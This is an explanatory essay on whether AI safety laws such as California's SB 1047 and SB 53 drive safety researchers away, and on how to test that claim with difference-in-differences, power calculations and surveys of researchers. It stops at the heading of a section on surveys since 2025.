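# Does AI safety regulation drive researchers away from safety work? How to judge the evidence

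## What the claim says and who makes it

AI safety regulation means binding rules meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A typical rule requires a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for dealing with what it finds, or report serious incidents to a government. The term excludes voluntary promises and laws about other problems with AI, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software. The best-known American examples are state laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office in September 2026, lists three: California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 from 2026, the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

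These rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same companies employ many of the people who do safety-relevant work, meaning research, testing, security or policy work intended mainly to make AI systems less dangerous. Capabilities research is work intended mainly to make the systems more able. Other safety researchers work at universities, such as at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or in government bodies such as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (renamed in 2025). A rough count for 2025 found about 1,100 full-time workers in the field, some 600 of them in technical research, so the loss of a few dozen people would be noticeable.

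Opponents of AI safety laws often say that such laws drive talent away. Most of them have engineers and company founders in mind, and the harm they fear is economic. A narrower worry is that a law meant to make AI safer might push out safety researchers, or take up their time with paperwork, and so partly defeat its own purpose. Evidence for the broad complaint does not by itself support the narrower one, though the two are easy to confuse. A state could, for example, lose hundreds of product engineers without losing any safety researchers.

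### Four versions of the claim

"Driving researchers away" covers at least four different events, and each would leave different traces.

The plainest version of the claim is that researchers leave the regulated state or country. For example, a San Francisco researcher who studies deception in AI models might take a job in another country because California has passed a testing law. If this happens often, departures from California should rise after the law by more than departures from similar places without one, and most among people whose employers the law covers. It would count against the claim if departures stayed flat or if new arrivals made up for them. A company's change of legal address would be very weak evidence, since a company can incorporate in another state without moving any staff.

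In employer switching, a researcher leaves a regulated company for an unregulated one, perhaps in the same city. Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a scientist could have escaped it by joining a start-up with cheaper models. If regulation causes this kind of switching, moves from covered to uncovered employers should start to rise when the rule takes effect. If they continue at their old rate, or if researchers mostly move to covered companies instead, that is evidence against the claim.

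Safety researchers also change employers for many reasons other than regulation. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published an appeal to researchers he had trained under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". His reason was that what those companies build is dangerous. If people took his advice in a year with a new safety law, employment records would not distinguish them from people who left because of the law. Many researchers also move the other way. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes AI companies drawing professors and students out of universities, for reasons unrelated to safety rules.

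In task diversion, safety staff keep their jobs but spend research time on compliance. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories on the forum LessWrong, gives a vivid example. In the first story, Alice, who works on a company's safety team, has to get a new model past a federal agency. The agency objects that the model is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Alice thinks this hardly matters. She is worried about abilities of the model that nobody has fully explored, and she has already spent two months studying them. Her manager agrees that the rules are out of date, but tells her to work only on the agency's objection or lose her job.

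This is fiction, and its writer offers it as an archetype. It establishes that task diversion could happen and tells us nothing about how often. The evidence that would settle the matter is dull: records of how safety staff spent their weeks before and after a rule. Fewer research hours per person would support the claim. If a company hired lawyers and compliance officers for the new duties and its researchers' hours held steady, that would count against it. (The size of the compliance burden, the staff time, money and delay that a rule imposes, is itself in dispute, notably between the writers Scott Alexander and Rohit Krishnan.)

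Entry deterrence means that graduates avoid going into safety work because rules make it less attractive or harder to learn. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, came close to making this claim in an August 2024 commentary that CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted at length. Li feared that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, and asked how universities would then train the next generation. For example, a student who had planned a thesis on the inner workings of such a model might find none worth studying and go into robotics instead. If this happened often, applications to safety doctorates, fellowships and jobs would fall relative to other branches of AI. Rising applications would be evidence against entry deterrence.

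Other academics expected the bill to increase safety research. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others argued that legal liability "will encourage more research" into ways of evaluating and reducing risk. More than thirty doctoral students signed it, but graduate students also signed the statement against the bill that CalChamber described. These students were the people whose entry into the field was in question, but neither group reported how the bill would affect their own career plans.

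The versions can be true or false separately, and a single rule can support one version and count against another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer covered by the Illinois requirement for outside auditors employs 50 safety researchers. Each spends a tenth of the week answering auditors' questions, which takes up the equivalent of five researchers' time. That is task diversion, but audit firms also hire 20 people for new safety jobs. If eight of them come from the developer's own research team, the developer has a staffing problem too, even though nobody has left the field. Counting only the departures or only the vacancies would give a misleading picture of the rule's effect.

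### The exodus that SB 1047 was supposed to cause

The talent argument was debated at length in public in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. No existing model was that large, according to the academics who supported the bill. Developers of such models would have had to test for severe risks and limit them, keep the ability to shut a model down, write and retain a safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General (Brice 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). The bill also provided for a public computing cluster with cheap access for researchers and start-ups, according to *Senator Wiener Responds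 to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. If a bill's provisions affect where researchers work, the cluster should have drawn some of them to California.

In June, more than 140 founders of AI start-ups signed a letter from Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches young companies, warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (quoted in Geek News Central, *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). On 6 August, NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital investors, predicted that the compliance burden would fall most heavily on small teams and encourage developers to move to other states or countries. Few small teams spend $100 million on training one model, so it is unclear which developers the association expected to move.

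Safety research itself came up mainly in a different argument, about open models. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that compliance costs could drive businesses out of the state, but it also argued that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. With fewer open models, safety researchers would have less to study. This is a serious point about the conditions of the work, and it could hold even if every researcher stayed.

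These early letters addressed a version of the bill that included criminal penalties. In August Wiener replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, and removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe happened. Predictions about the June text therefore may not apply to the text the legislature voted on.

OpenAI's letter came after those changes, on 21 August, over the signature of its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Kwon gave no figure, survey or example in support, and did not single out safety researchers. He wanted federal rules instead of state ones, which suggests that he objected to a state acting alone at least as much as to the duties themselves. (A federal law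 would remove the reason to leave for another state, though any reason to leave the country would remain.)

In the same letter, Kwon made a second prediction about talent that fits poorly with the first. He wrote that if states competed with the federal government for "scarce talent and resources", they would dilute public agencies' limited expertise. This assumes that the law would make governments want more people who understand severe AI risks. Both predictions could come true if product engineers left while safety specialists received competing offers. The second prediction matters more for the supply of safety-relevant work, and it implies rising demand for the people who do it.

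Brice reported that Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing California a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted his complaint that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". His point about jurisdiction is good but limited. A company that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would not have escaped the bill, and neither would an engineer who moved with it. But a company could also have withheld its models from California, as Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned and Kwon repeated. Wiener's reply also doesn't address researchers who leave for an employer below the $100 million threshold, or those who stay and spend time on compliance paperwork.

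On 23 August, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), responded to the company in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They called the fears of a mass exodus "contrived" and wrote that OpenAI had voiced the same fears about the European Union's AI Act, which had not come true. They added that California was the best place in the world for AI research and repeated Wiener's point that the bill would still apply to a company that left the state.

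The European precedent is a reason to discount a company's warnings that it will leave, but it is much weaker evidence about individuals, who can leave a place while their employer stays. Saunders and Kokotajlo were also campaigning for the bill, just as OpenAI was campaigning against it, and neither side had counted any departures. Perhaps the most telling evidence in their letter is their own experience. Both had joined OpenAI to work on making its systems safe, and both resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. They left when there was very little regulation to flee. Two cases can't show what is typical, but they fit the view that binding rules could help frontier developers keep safety-minded staff.

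Anthropic's position on the bill is relevant to task diversion. It opposed an earlier version, but after the amendments it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the harms, though it remained wary of expansive reporting requirements. Saunders and Kokotajlo quote its judgement that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". Anthropic expected to bear that burden itself, so its judgement is modest evidence against the idea that paperwork would overwhelm safety teams. However, the judgement was a forecast, and Anthropic had just won many of the changes it asked for.

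The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models it covered. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous, and would burden large models even in harmless uses. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and praised its workforce, but he did not predict that anyone would leave. Because the bill never took effect, we can't tell whether it would have caused the predicted exodus.

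Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, a milder law, replaced SB 1047. It drew on recommendations from a group of experts convened by Newsom. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, SB 53 requires companies to publish safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It dropped SB 1047's outside audits. Early in 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for a month, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The predictions of 2024 were about a stricter law, so what companies have done since such laws took effect can't directly vindicate them.

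### Would limits leave the field to the less careful?

In an older argument about talent, what matters is which researchers a rule drives away. It comes from a 2023 debate about whether governments should pause the training of the most advanced models. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that any realistic pause would bind only some countries, and that one result would be "a brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to companies based elsewhere. She added that remote work would let them do this without leaving home, so her brain drain involves switching to a foreign employer but not necessarily relocating. Others, she argued, would join illegal labs inside the pausing countries and rent computing power abroad.

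Belrose's essay also describes safety researchers who stay and find their work harder. They would be able to test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and might need government approval for experiments that could also make AI more capable. She expected this to slow safety research much as the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. She presented all of this as prediction, conceded that some of it was probably wrong, and cited no record of researchers who had moved.

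The writer Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), made a similar point, that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so weak enforcement hurts them and spares their rivals.

Belrose's critics mostly did not address her prediction about how researchers would respond. The exchanges that Alexander recorded concern the history of arms control, the value of older safety theory, and whether well-behaved language models are evidence of anything. David Manheim, who favoured a pause backed by a regulator, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and pointed to the successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One commenter on Belrose's essay thought the whole question depended on whether other countries would join, which matters for the brain drain because researchers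 can only escape to places with looser rules. Another line of reply treated a national pause as a stop-gap on the way to international regulation, and Belrose answered that nobody can assume it will lead there. These replies concern how many places would have looser rules and for how long, with little discussion of who would move to them.

So does the argument need researchers to differ in caution, in mobility, or in both? Give every researcher a level of caution $c$ and a probability $p$ of leaving once the limit takes effect. Then the expected gap between the leavers and everybody is

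$$\bar{c}_{\text{leavers}} - \bar{c}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c, p)}{\bar{p}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of leaving. The leavers are less careful than average only if the covariance is negative, that is, if less careful people are more likely to go. When everyone is equally careful, or everyone is equally likely to leave, the covariance is zero and there is no selection, however many people go.

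In an invented example, half of 1,000 researchers are careful and half are less so. If 2% of the careful half and 10% of the other half emigrate, 10 careful and 50 less careful researchers leave. Five in six emigrants are then less careful, but the careful share of those who stay rises only from 50% to 52%. If 6% of each half emigrates instead, 60 people still leave, but they have the same mix of careful and less careful researchers as the original group.

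More and less cautious researchers must therefore differ in how likely they are to leave, but they need not differ in mobility, meaning passports, savings and family ties. Two researchers who are equally free to go will choose differently if one thinks the pause is sensible and the other thinks it wastes their best years. Differences in caution can thus produce the whole effect, as long as people can move at all. Differences in mobility might strengthen, cancel or reverse it. If careful researchers were younger and less tied down, for example, the emigrants could be the more careful group. Remote work supports Belrose's argument because it makes everyone mobile. Alexander's version, which is about companies, relies on weak enforcement instead of mobility.

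A separate argument holds that regulation does harm because of where researchers move, even if those who leave are no different from those who stay. In another of the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the United States bans most AI work, and a small diaspora of ordinary researchers settles in India and Australia. Within one to four years the technology is back to its earlier level, now in countries that care less about safety. Rebutting this argument would require showing that the other countries have decent rules or that the emigrants achieve less there. A finding that careful and careless people leave at the same rate would refute the selection argument but not this one.

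Both arguments are weaker when applied to the laws now in force. An ambitious capabilities researcher would gain a great deal by escaping a pause, which forbids the work itself, but much less by escaping SB 53, which requires published protocols and incident reports. If Belrose is right about who leaves, safety researchers are among the last to go, so her argument doesn't support the claim that rules drive them abroad. It does support the worry that those who stay will have weaker models to study and more permissions to seek. To test whether less careful researchers are more likely to leave, one would have to record researchers' attitudes before a rule passed, from what they had published or signed, and then compare how many of the careful and the less careful left. Neither Belrose nor Alexander had such data.

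## How to test whether a rule moved researchers

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI safety law changed where researchers work or how they spend their time. Economists have methods for testing this kind of effect, and have recently used some of them to study other questions about AI researchers. California's SB 53 can illustrate how such a test would work.

The tester first has to pick one version of the claim, such as employer switching, in which safety researchers leave companies that SB 53 covers for companies that it doesn't. The tester then defines the group exposed to the rule. For employer switching, this is everyone who did safety-relevant work at a covered company on some date before the bill looked likely to pass, and they stay in the group whatever they do later. A list of people holding safety jobs in 2026 would miss anyone the law had already driven out and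 anyone whose manager had moved them to a compliance post.

The outcome measured has to match the version of the claim being tested. A test of employer switching has to track where researchers go, because a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still works for a company the law covers, so a raw exit rate would overstate the effect. The other versions require data on departures from the state, research hours or applications.

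Choosing a comparison group is harder. It should consist of people whose moves would have followed the same course as the exposed group's if the law had never passed. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) faced a similar problem in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, when they asked whether publishing a paper leads to a job at a big technology company. They compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors had higher referee ratings, and more of them worked in academia, so the economists gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled them in referee ratings, demographics and job history. After this weighting, the two groups no longer differed in their trends in moves to top companies before the decision.

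Because a safety law doesn't assign researchers to groups at random, as a lottery would, the best comparison group is probably safety researchers at developers just too small for the law to cover, and there may be few of them. Strict matching also excludes people who have no close match. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) matched professors who changed institution with similar ones who stayed, but about 46% of the movers had no acceptable match and were dropped. Senior safety researchers at frontier developers are more unusual than most professors, so an even larger share of them could well go unmatched.

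Finally, the tester should choose which date to use before looking at the departures. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on whichever date gives the biggest jump. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), which describes a dataset of safety rules. The tester could use either of these dates or an earlier one.

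### What each data source misses

Five kinds of record could supply the outcome, and no single one can test all four versions of the claim.

| Source | What it records | What it could help test |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and payroll records | Employer, place and pay | Employer switching; relocation within a country |
| Online professional profiles | Jobs and dates, as workers report them | Employer switching; relocation |
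| Author affiliations on papers | Where authors work and on what topic | Moves and entry among people who publish |
| Job advertisements | Posts that employers want to fill | New compliance posts; openings for graduates |
| Staff time records | Hours spent on each activity | Task diversion |

Payroll records are the most reliable evidence of where researchers worked. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau files that cover over 95% of private-sector jobs. These files list each worker's employer and quarterly pay but not their hours, and they omit contract income and some doctoral stipends. The economists identified AI researchers by their papers, so the sample excludes safety engineers who have never published. The earnings data end in 2021, before any of the state laws existed.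 When someone disappears from the files, it is hard to tell whether they have emigrated, become self-employed or stopped working.

Online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, are more recent and cover many countries, but people rewrite them. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how American profiles had looked month by month. About one user in five, and nearly one in three in technology, had edited the title or description of a job they had already left. Using the 2026 profiles to measure AI skills in 2022 would give a figure about 30% too high. The edits cluster around job moves, which makes it harder to tell whether a rule moved researchers, because the people who switch employers are also the most likely to have just relabelled their old work. Copies of the profiles saved before the law would mostly solve this.

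The problem of coverage would remain. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ends its analysis at 2022, before the state laws begin, because the records of job changes deteriorate after that year. Counts from profiles can also swing sharply. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reported that in 2025 the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 117% in Italy and fell by 45% in France, and warned that methodology might explain some of these changes. The figures came from Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which used a language model to sort 1.6 million AI workers by type of job. The model classified 80% of a hand-checked test set correctly.

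That error rate may be tolerable for a whole country's AI workforce, but safety researchers are a tiny share of it and their job titles rarely identify them. A "research scientist" may study deception in models or make the models faster. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 AI workers do safety research, and a classifier finds 800 of them but wrongly labels 1% of the other workers as safety researchers. That adds 990 people, so more than half of the "safety" group does other work. If a law raised exits among real safety researchers by 4 percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, the measured rise would be only 1.8 points. A list compiled by hand before the law, using papers and team pages, would be slow to make but much more accurate.

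Papers show what someone works on, but researchers who join companies publish less (65% less per year in Akcigit and colleagues' data), so there are fewer papers to go on just after the move the tester wants to observe. A safety researcher who left Berkeley for a frontier developer and stopped publishing would look like a loss to the field, even if they still worked on safety. If the move came soon after a law, this error would make regulation look worse than it is.

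Job advertisements can help show whether covered companies start hiring compliance officers or more safety researchers. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) uses American listings from company career pages and job boards to compare demand for occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. The same approach could work for a law. However, advertisements don't show who leaves, and they miss people hired through personal contacts.

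Published hiring indices need particular care. The best-known one, from the OECD's AI observatory, is the ratio of growth in AI-skilled hiring to growth in all hiring. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a ratio can rise because AI hiring grew or because other hiring shrank, and users cannot tell which because the provider does not release the underlying counts. A fall in a regulated state's index might mean only that hiring outside AI grew quickly there.

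Staff time records would settle whether a rule diverted researchers from research to compliance, but the companies hold those records, and some hours are hard to classify. If a researcher tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge and the result goes into both a scientific paper and a legally required report, the hours could count as either research or compliance. Since the company records the hours and may have a view about the law, the categories should be defined in advance.

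### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In an example with invented numbers, a state law covers 500 researchers, and 500 similar researchers elsewhere are the comparison group. The outcome is the number who leave their employer for one outside the law's reach. In the comparison group, this means counting the moves that would have fit that description if the law had applied to them.

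| | Year before the law | Year after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered researchers | 70 leave (14%) | 95 leave (19%) | +5 points |
| Comparison researchers | 60 leave (12%) | 75 leave (15%) | +3 points |
| Gap between the groups | 2 points | 4 points | +2 points |

An opponent of the law could say that exits from covered companies rose by 5 points. But exits rose by 3 points where there was no law, perhaps because the whole industry was hiring. The estimate of the law's effect is

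$$(19 - 14) - (15 - 12) = 2 \text{ percentage points,}$$

or ten extra departures among 500 people. The permanent gap between the groups disappears in the subtraction, so they need not have started with the same exit rate.

*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the calculation. Parallel trends means that exits in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. No anticipation means that nobody acted on the law before the "after" period began, and no spillover means that the law did not affect the comparison group. All three are harder to defend for AI safety laws, which also apply to very few employers.

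The small number of employers makes false alarms likely. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with 100 unaffected units and no true effect, then ran a standard test that should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with five affected units and 84% of the time with one. With only one affected unit, there is no way to estimate from that unit how much it would have varied anyway, so the usual formula treats its random variation as zero. Data on thousands of employees doesn't help much if they all work for the same few companies, because one reorganisation or unpopular chief executive can affect many of them at once.

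One test is to pretend in turn that each unaffected state had passed the law, and check whether the change in the state that did pass it stands out from the changes in the others. With 19 other states, even the most extreme result has a one-in-20 chance of arising by luck. Few states have enough safety researchers to be worth including.

Another difficulty is that researchers may react to a law after it is announced but before it is enforced. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) explains that most researchers take the "no anticipation" assumption to mean that news of a planned policy does not change behaviour. That is hard to believe of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025).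 In California, anyone who followed the fight over SB 1047 could have expected from 2024 on that some law would pass. Suppose that ten of the 70 covered researchers who left in the table's "before" year did so because they saw the law coming. Then the true starting rate was 12%, and the law's effect was 4 points instead of 2.

*Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to move the start date back to when people could first have reacted and to check for parallel trends before that. For SB 53 this would probably mean ending the "before" period in 2023. But more other things change over a longer interval, and an early rise in exits may reflect either anticipation or a trend that was already diverging. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) deals with cases where the assumptions of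 no anticipation and parallel trends may fail together.

Spillover is hard to avoid because these laws can apply to companies outside the places that pass them. Senator Wiener made this point about SB 1047, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the European rules can create obligations even for researchers in the United States. A covered developer's staff in London or Texas may do the same compliance work as their colleagues in San Francisco. If they serve as the comparison group, the test will miss part of the law's effect because both groups are affected. Grouping researchers by employer instead of location avoids much of this problem, but New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, leaving fewer unaffected employers.

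Relocation poses a more basic problem. If moving away doesn't exempt anyone from the rule, there is little reason to expect anyone to move. A finding of no effect would then reflect the law's reach, so it would not show how researchers would respond to a rule they could escape by moving.

Other events in the same months may also have moved researchers. Interface notes that in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, the Trump administration announced an extra $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, mention reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million that year, and that it cut more than 600 AI jobs in October. These events could have increased departures from Californian companies more than from companies elsewhere, and someone who only compared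 departures before and after the law would attribute the whole change to it.

A tester could look separately at American-born researchers, whom the visa fee doesn't affect. They could also compare safety researchers with capabilities researchers at the same companies, and check whether the gap between the two groups changed more than it did at companies the law doesn't cover. This comparison removes the effect of a pay shock only if the shock hits both groups equally, and it can't detect the effect of a law that drives out both equally.

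### How large an effect would have to be

Even if every assumption held, the field may be too small for a useful answer. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. For two groups of $n$ people with a yearly exit rate $p$, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, using a test at the 5% level, is roughly

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{500}} \approx 0.063.$$

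The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance difference between the groups, which here is about 2.3 percentage points. The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. With 500 researchers in each group and 15% leaving each year, a law would therefore have to raise exits by about 6.3 points, from 75 people to about 107, for the study to have that chance of detecting the change.

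This is optimistic because the formula compares the groups only in a single year after the law. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the gap from the year before, which has random variation of its own. With one year on each side and independent variation, the smallest detectable effect rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to 8.9 points. Even with the simpler comparison, a study would need about 5,000 people in each group to detect the 2-point effect of the invented law in the table. The rough count for 2025 is some 600 technical safety researchers worldwide. With 100 people in each group, the smallest effect the simpler comparison could detect is 14 points, so exits would have to almost double.

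The formula also assumes that each departure is an independent decision. If colleagues tend to leave together, 500 people at five companies provide less information than 500 people at 500 companies. The loss can be large. Bertamini and colleagues had data on AI hiring and employment from at least 24 European countries, but a few countries supplied so much of the useful variation that the data were equivalent to only about 2.3 independent countries. With so few, the multiplier of 2.8 grows to almost 9. With the standard error above, that would put the threshold at about 20 points, more than the entire yearly exit rate.

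A study that finds no effect can still provide evidence about how large the effect could be. Suppose the simpler comparison, with 500 people in each group, finds exactly equal exit rates. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. That would be good evidence against a mass exodus, because a law that drove out an additional tenth of the researchers would rarely produce such a result. But the data would still be compatible with up to about 22 extra departures a year in a group of 500.

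A null result is only weak evidence against smaller effects. The study will produce one about 86% of the time if the law drives out ten of the 500 researchers each year, and 95% of the time if the law has no effect. A null result is thus only about 1.1 times as likely if the law has no effect, and it should hardly change anyone's mind about which is the case.

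## What AI researchers say they want from a job or a country

With so few safety researchers to count, an alternative is to ask them whether a safety law would make them leave. No published survey appears to have done this. Several surveys have covered what AI researchers want from a job or a country, and a few have covered their views on regulation. The most detailed ones date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT and before any of the state safety laws. Their numbers are out of date, but they are still useful for working out what kind of rule would bother researchers.

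### Choosing a country

*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed in September and October 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading conferences on machine learning. Of these, 524 (17%) replied. They could tick as many as they liked of six factors that might matter in a move to another country. Most ticked professional opportunities (91%), lifestyle and culture (79%), the destination's political climate (66%) and personal relations there (60%). Fewer ticked ease of immigration or incentives to come (47%) and immigration difficulties in their current country (24%).

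Respondents give nothing up by ticking a box, so these figures show how many people care about a factor at all, but not how much. "Professional opportunities" is also broad enough to hide the effect of a law. If a developer closed its San Francisco office because of a testing rule and its staff followed the jobs to London, those staff would probably tick that box.

In the United States, 69% of respondents picked visas and immigration as a serious problem for AI research in their country, compared with 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada and 16% in China. Researchers do resent some government rules, then, but their views on visas are weak evidence of how they would react to a law requiring incident reports. A visa rule can force a particular person to leave the country, while a safety law puts duties on that person's employer.

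The team also asked people which countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58% named it. Even if everyone judged their own chances correctly, the share who move there might be as low as 15%, if those 58% each had a chance just above 25% and nobody else moved (0.58 × 0.25). It might also be more than two-thirds, if the 58% were almost certain to move and everyone else had a chance of about 25% (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.25).

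The figure for researchers already in the United States is more useful for judging relocation. Only 37% of them ruled out every other country at that threshold. Years before any state passed an AI safety law, then, nearly two-thirds thought they had a fair chance of moving abroad. If the same survey in California today found that 60% of researchers might leave, that result would not be unusual.

People can also admire a country but say they wouldn't move there. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the study, cites a 2012 poll of *Nature* readers. More than 60% expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would relocate there.

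### Choosing a job

The closest thing to direct evidence on employer switching and task diversion is a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) wrote to 2,325 people with recent doctorates from leading American AI programmes and received 254 complete replies (11%) between November 2019 and January 2020. Academics were over-represented, with 54% of respondents working in universities, compared with 34% of similar graduates in career records.

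Respondents rated how important nine factors were in making a job attractive. Between 64% and 70% gave the top rating to each of four factors: growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the ability to pursue their own research interests. About half gave it to location, salary and social impact.

These answers suggest that researchers would mind having their time diverted from research. Someone who spends a day a week writing reports for a regulator has less time for the research that drew them to the job. But the answers don't show how many hours the rules take, and a safety researcher might find some of the required testing interesting.

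Respondents also said which kinds of employer they would consider. Three-quarters were likely to consider a university and 68% a large company, but only 44% a small company, 34% a nonprofit and 31% a government body. If these preferences still hold, a researcher who wanted to escape a law on frontier developers would be more likely to go to a university than to a start-up below the threshold. That is still employer switching, but a university researcher may well continue to do safety work. (The survey covered AI graduates in general. People who have already chosen safety research may be much keener on nonprofits.)

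### What work researchers would refuse

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports what the 524 conference authors also said about ethics and governance. Each person saw two of three military uses of AI. Of those who saw the item on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets by themselves, 58% strongly opposed researchers in their country working on them. Among those who saw the other items, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. That answer combines two different acts, since someone who threatens to resign may stay if the employer gives in.

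CSET found less hostility when it asked about the Pentagon more broadly. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey emailed to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020. Only 160, or 4%, replied. Of those who answered a general question about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter felt negative.

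In an experiment within the survey, people's willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Each person read about one randomly chosen contract and said whether they would work on it. Of those who read about software to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective. Only 19 people read the headset version, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20% to 65%, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant when the versions were pooled. A later CSET comparison with another survey reached the same general conclusion, that most technology workers were willing to do Pentagon work and that their views depended on its use.

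Researchers say they would resign over the purpose of their work. A law like SB 53 mostly changes how a company documents its work, which seems a much less likely reason to resign. This is weak evidence against the claim that such laws make researchers switch employers, because nobody in either survey had the chance to say they would quit over procedure.

### Surveys since 2025

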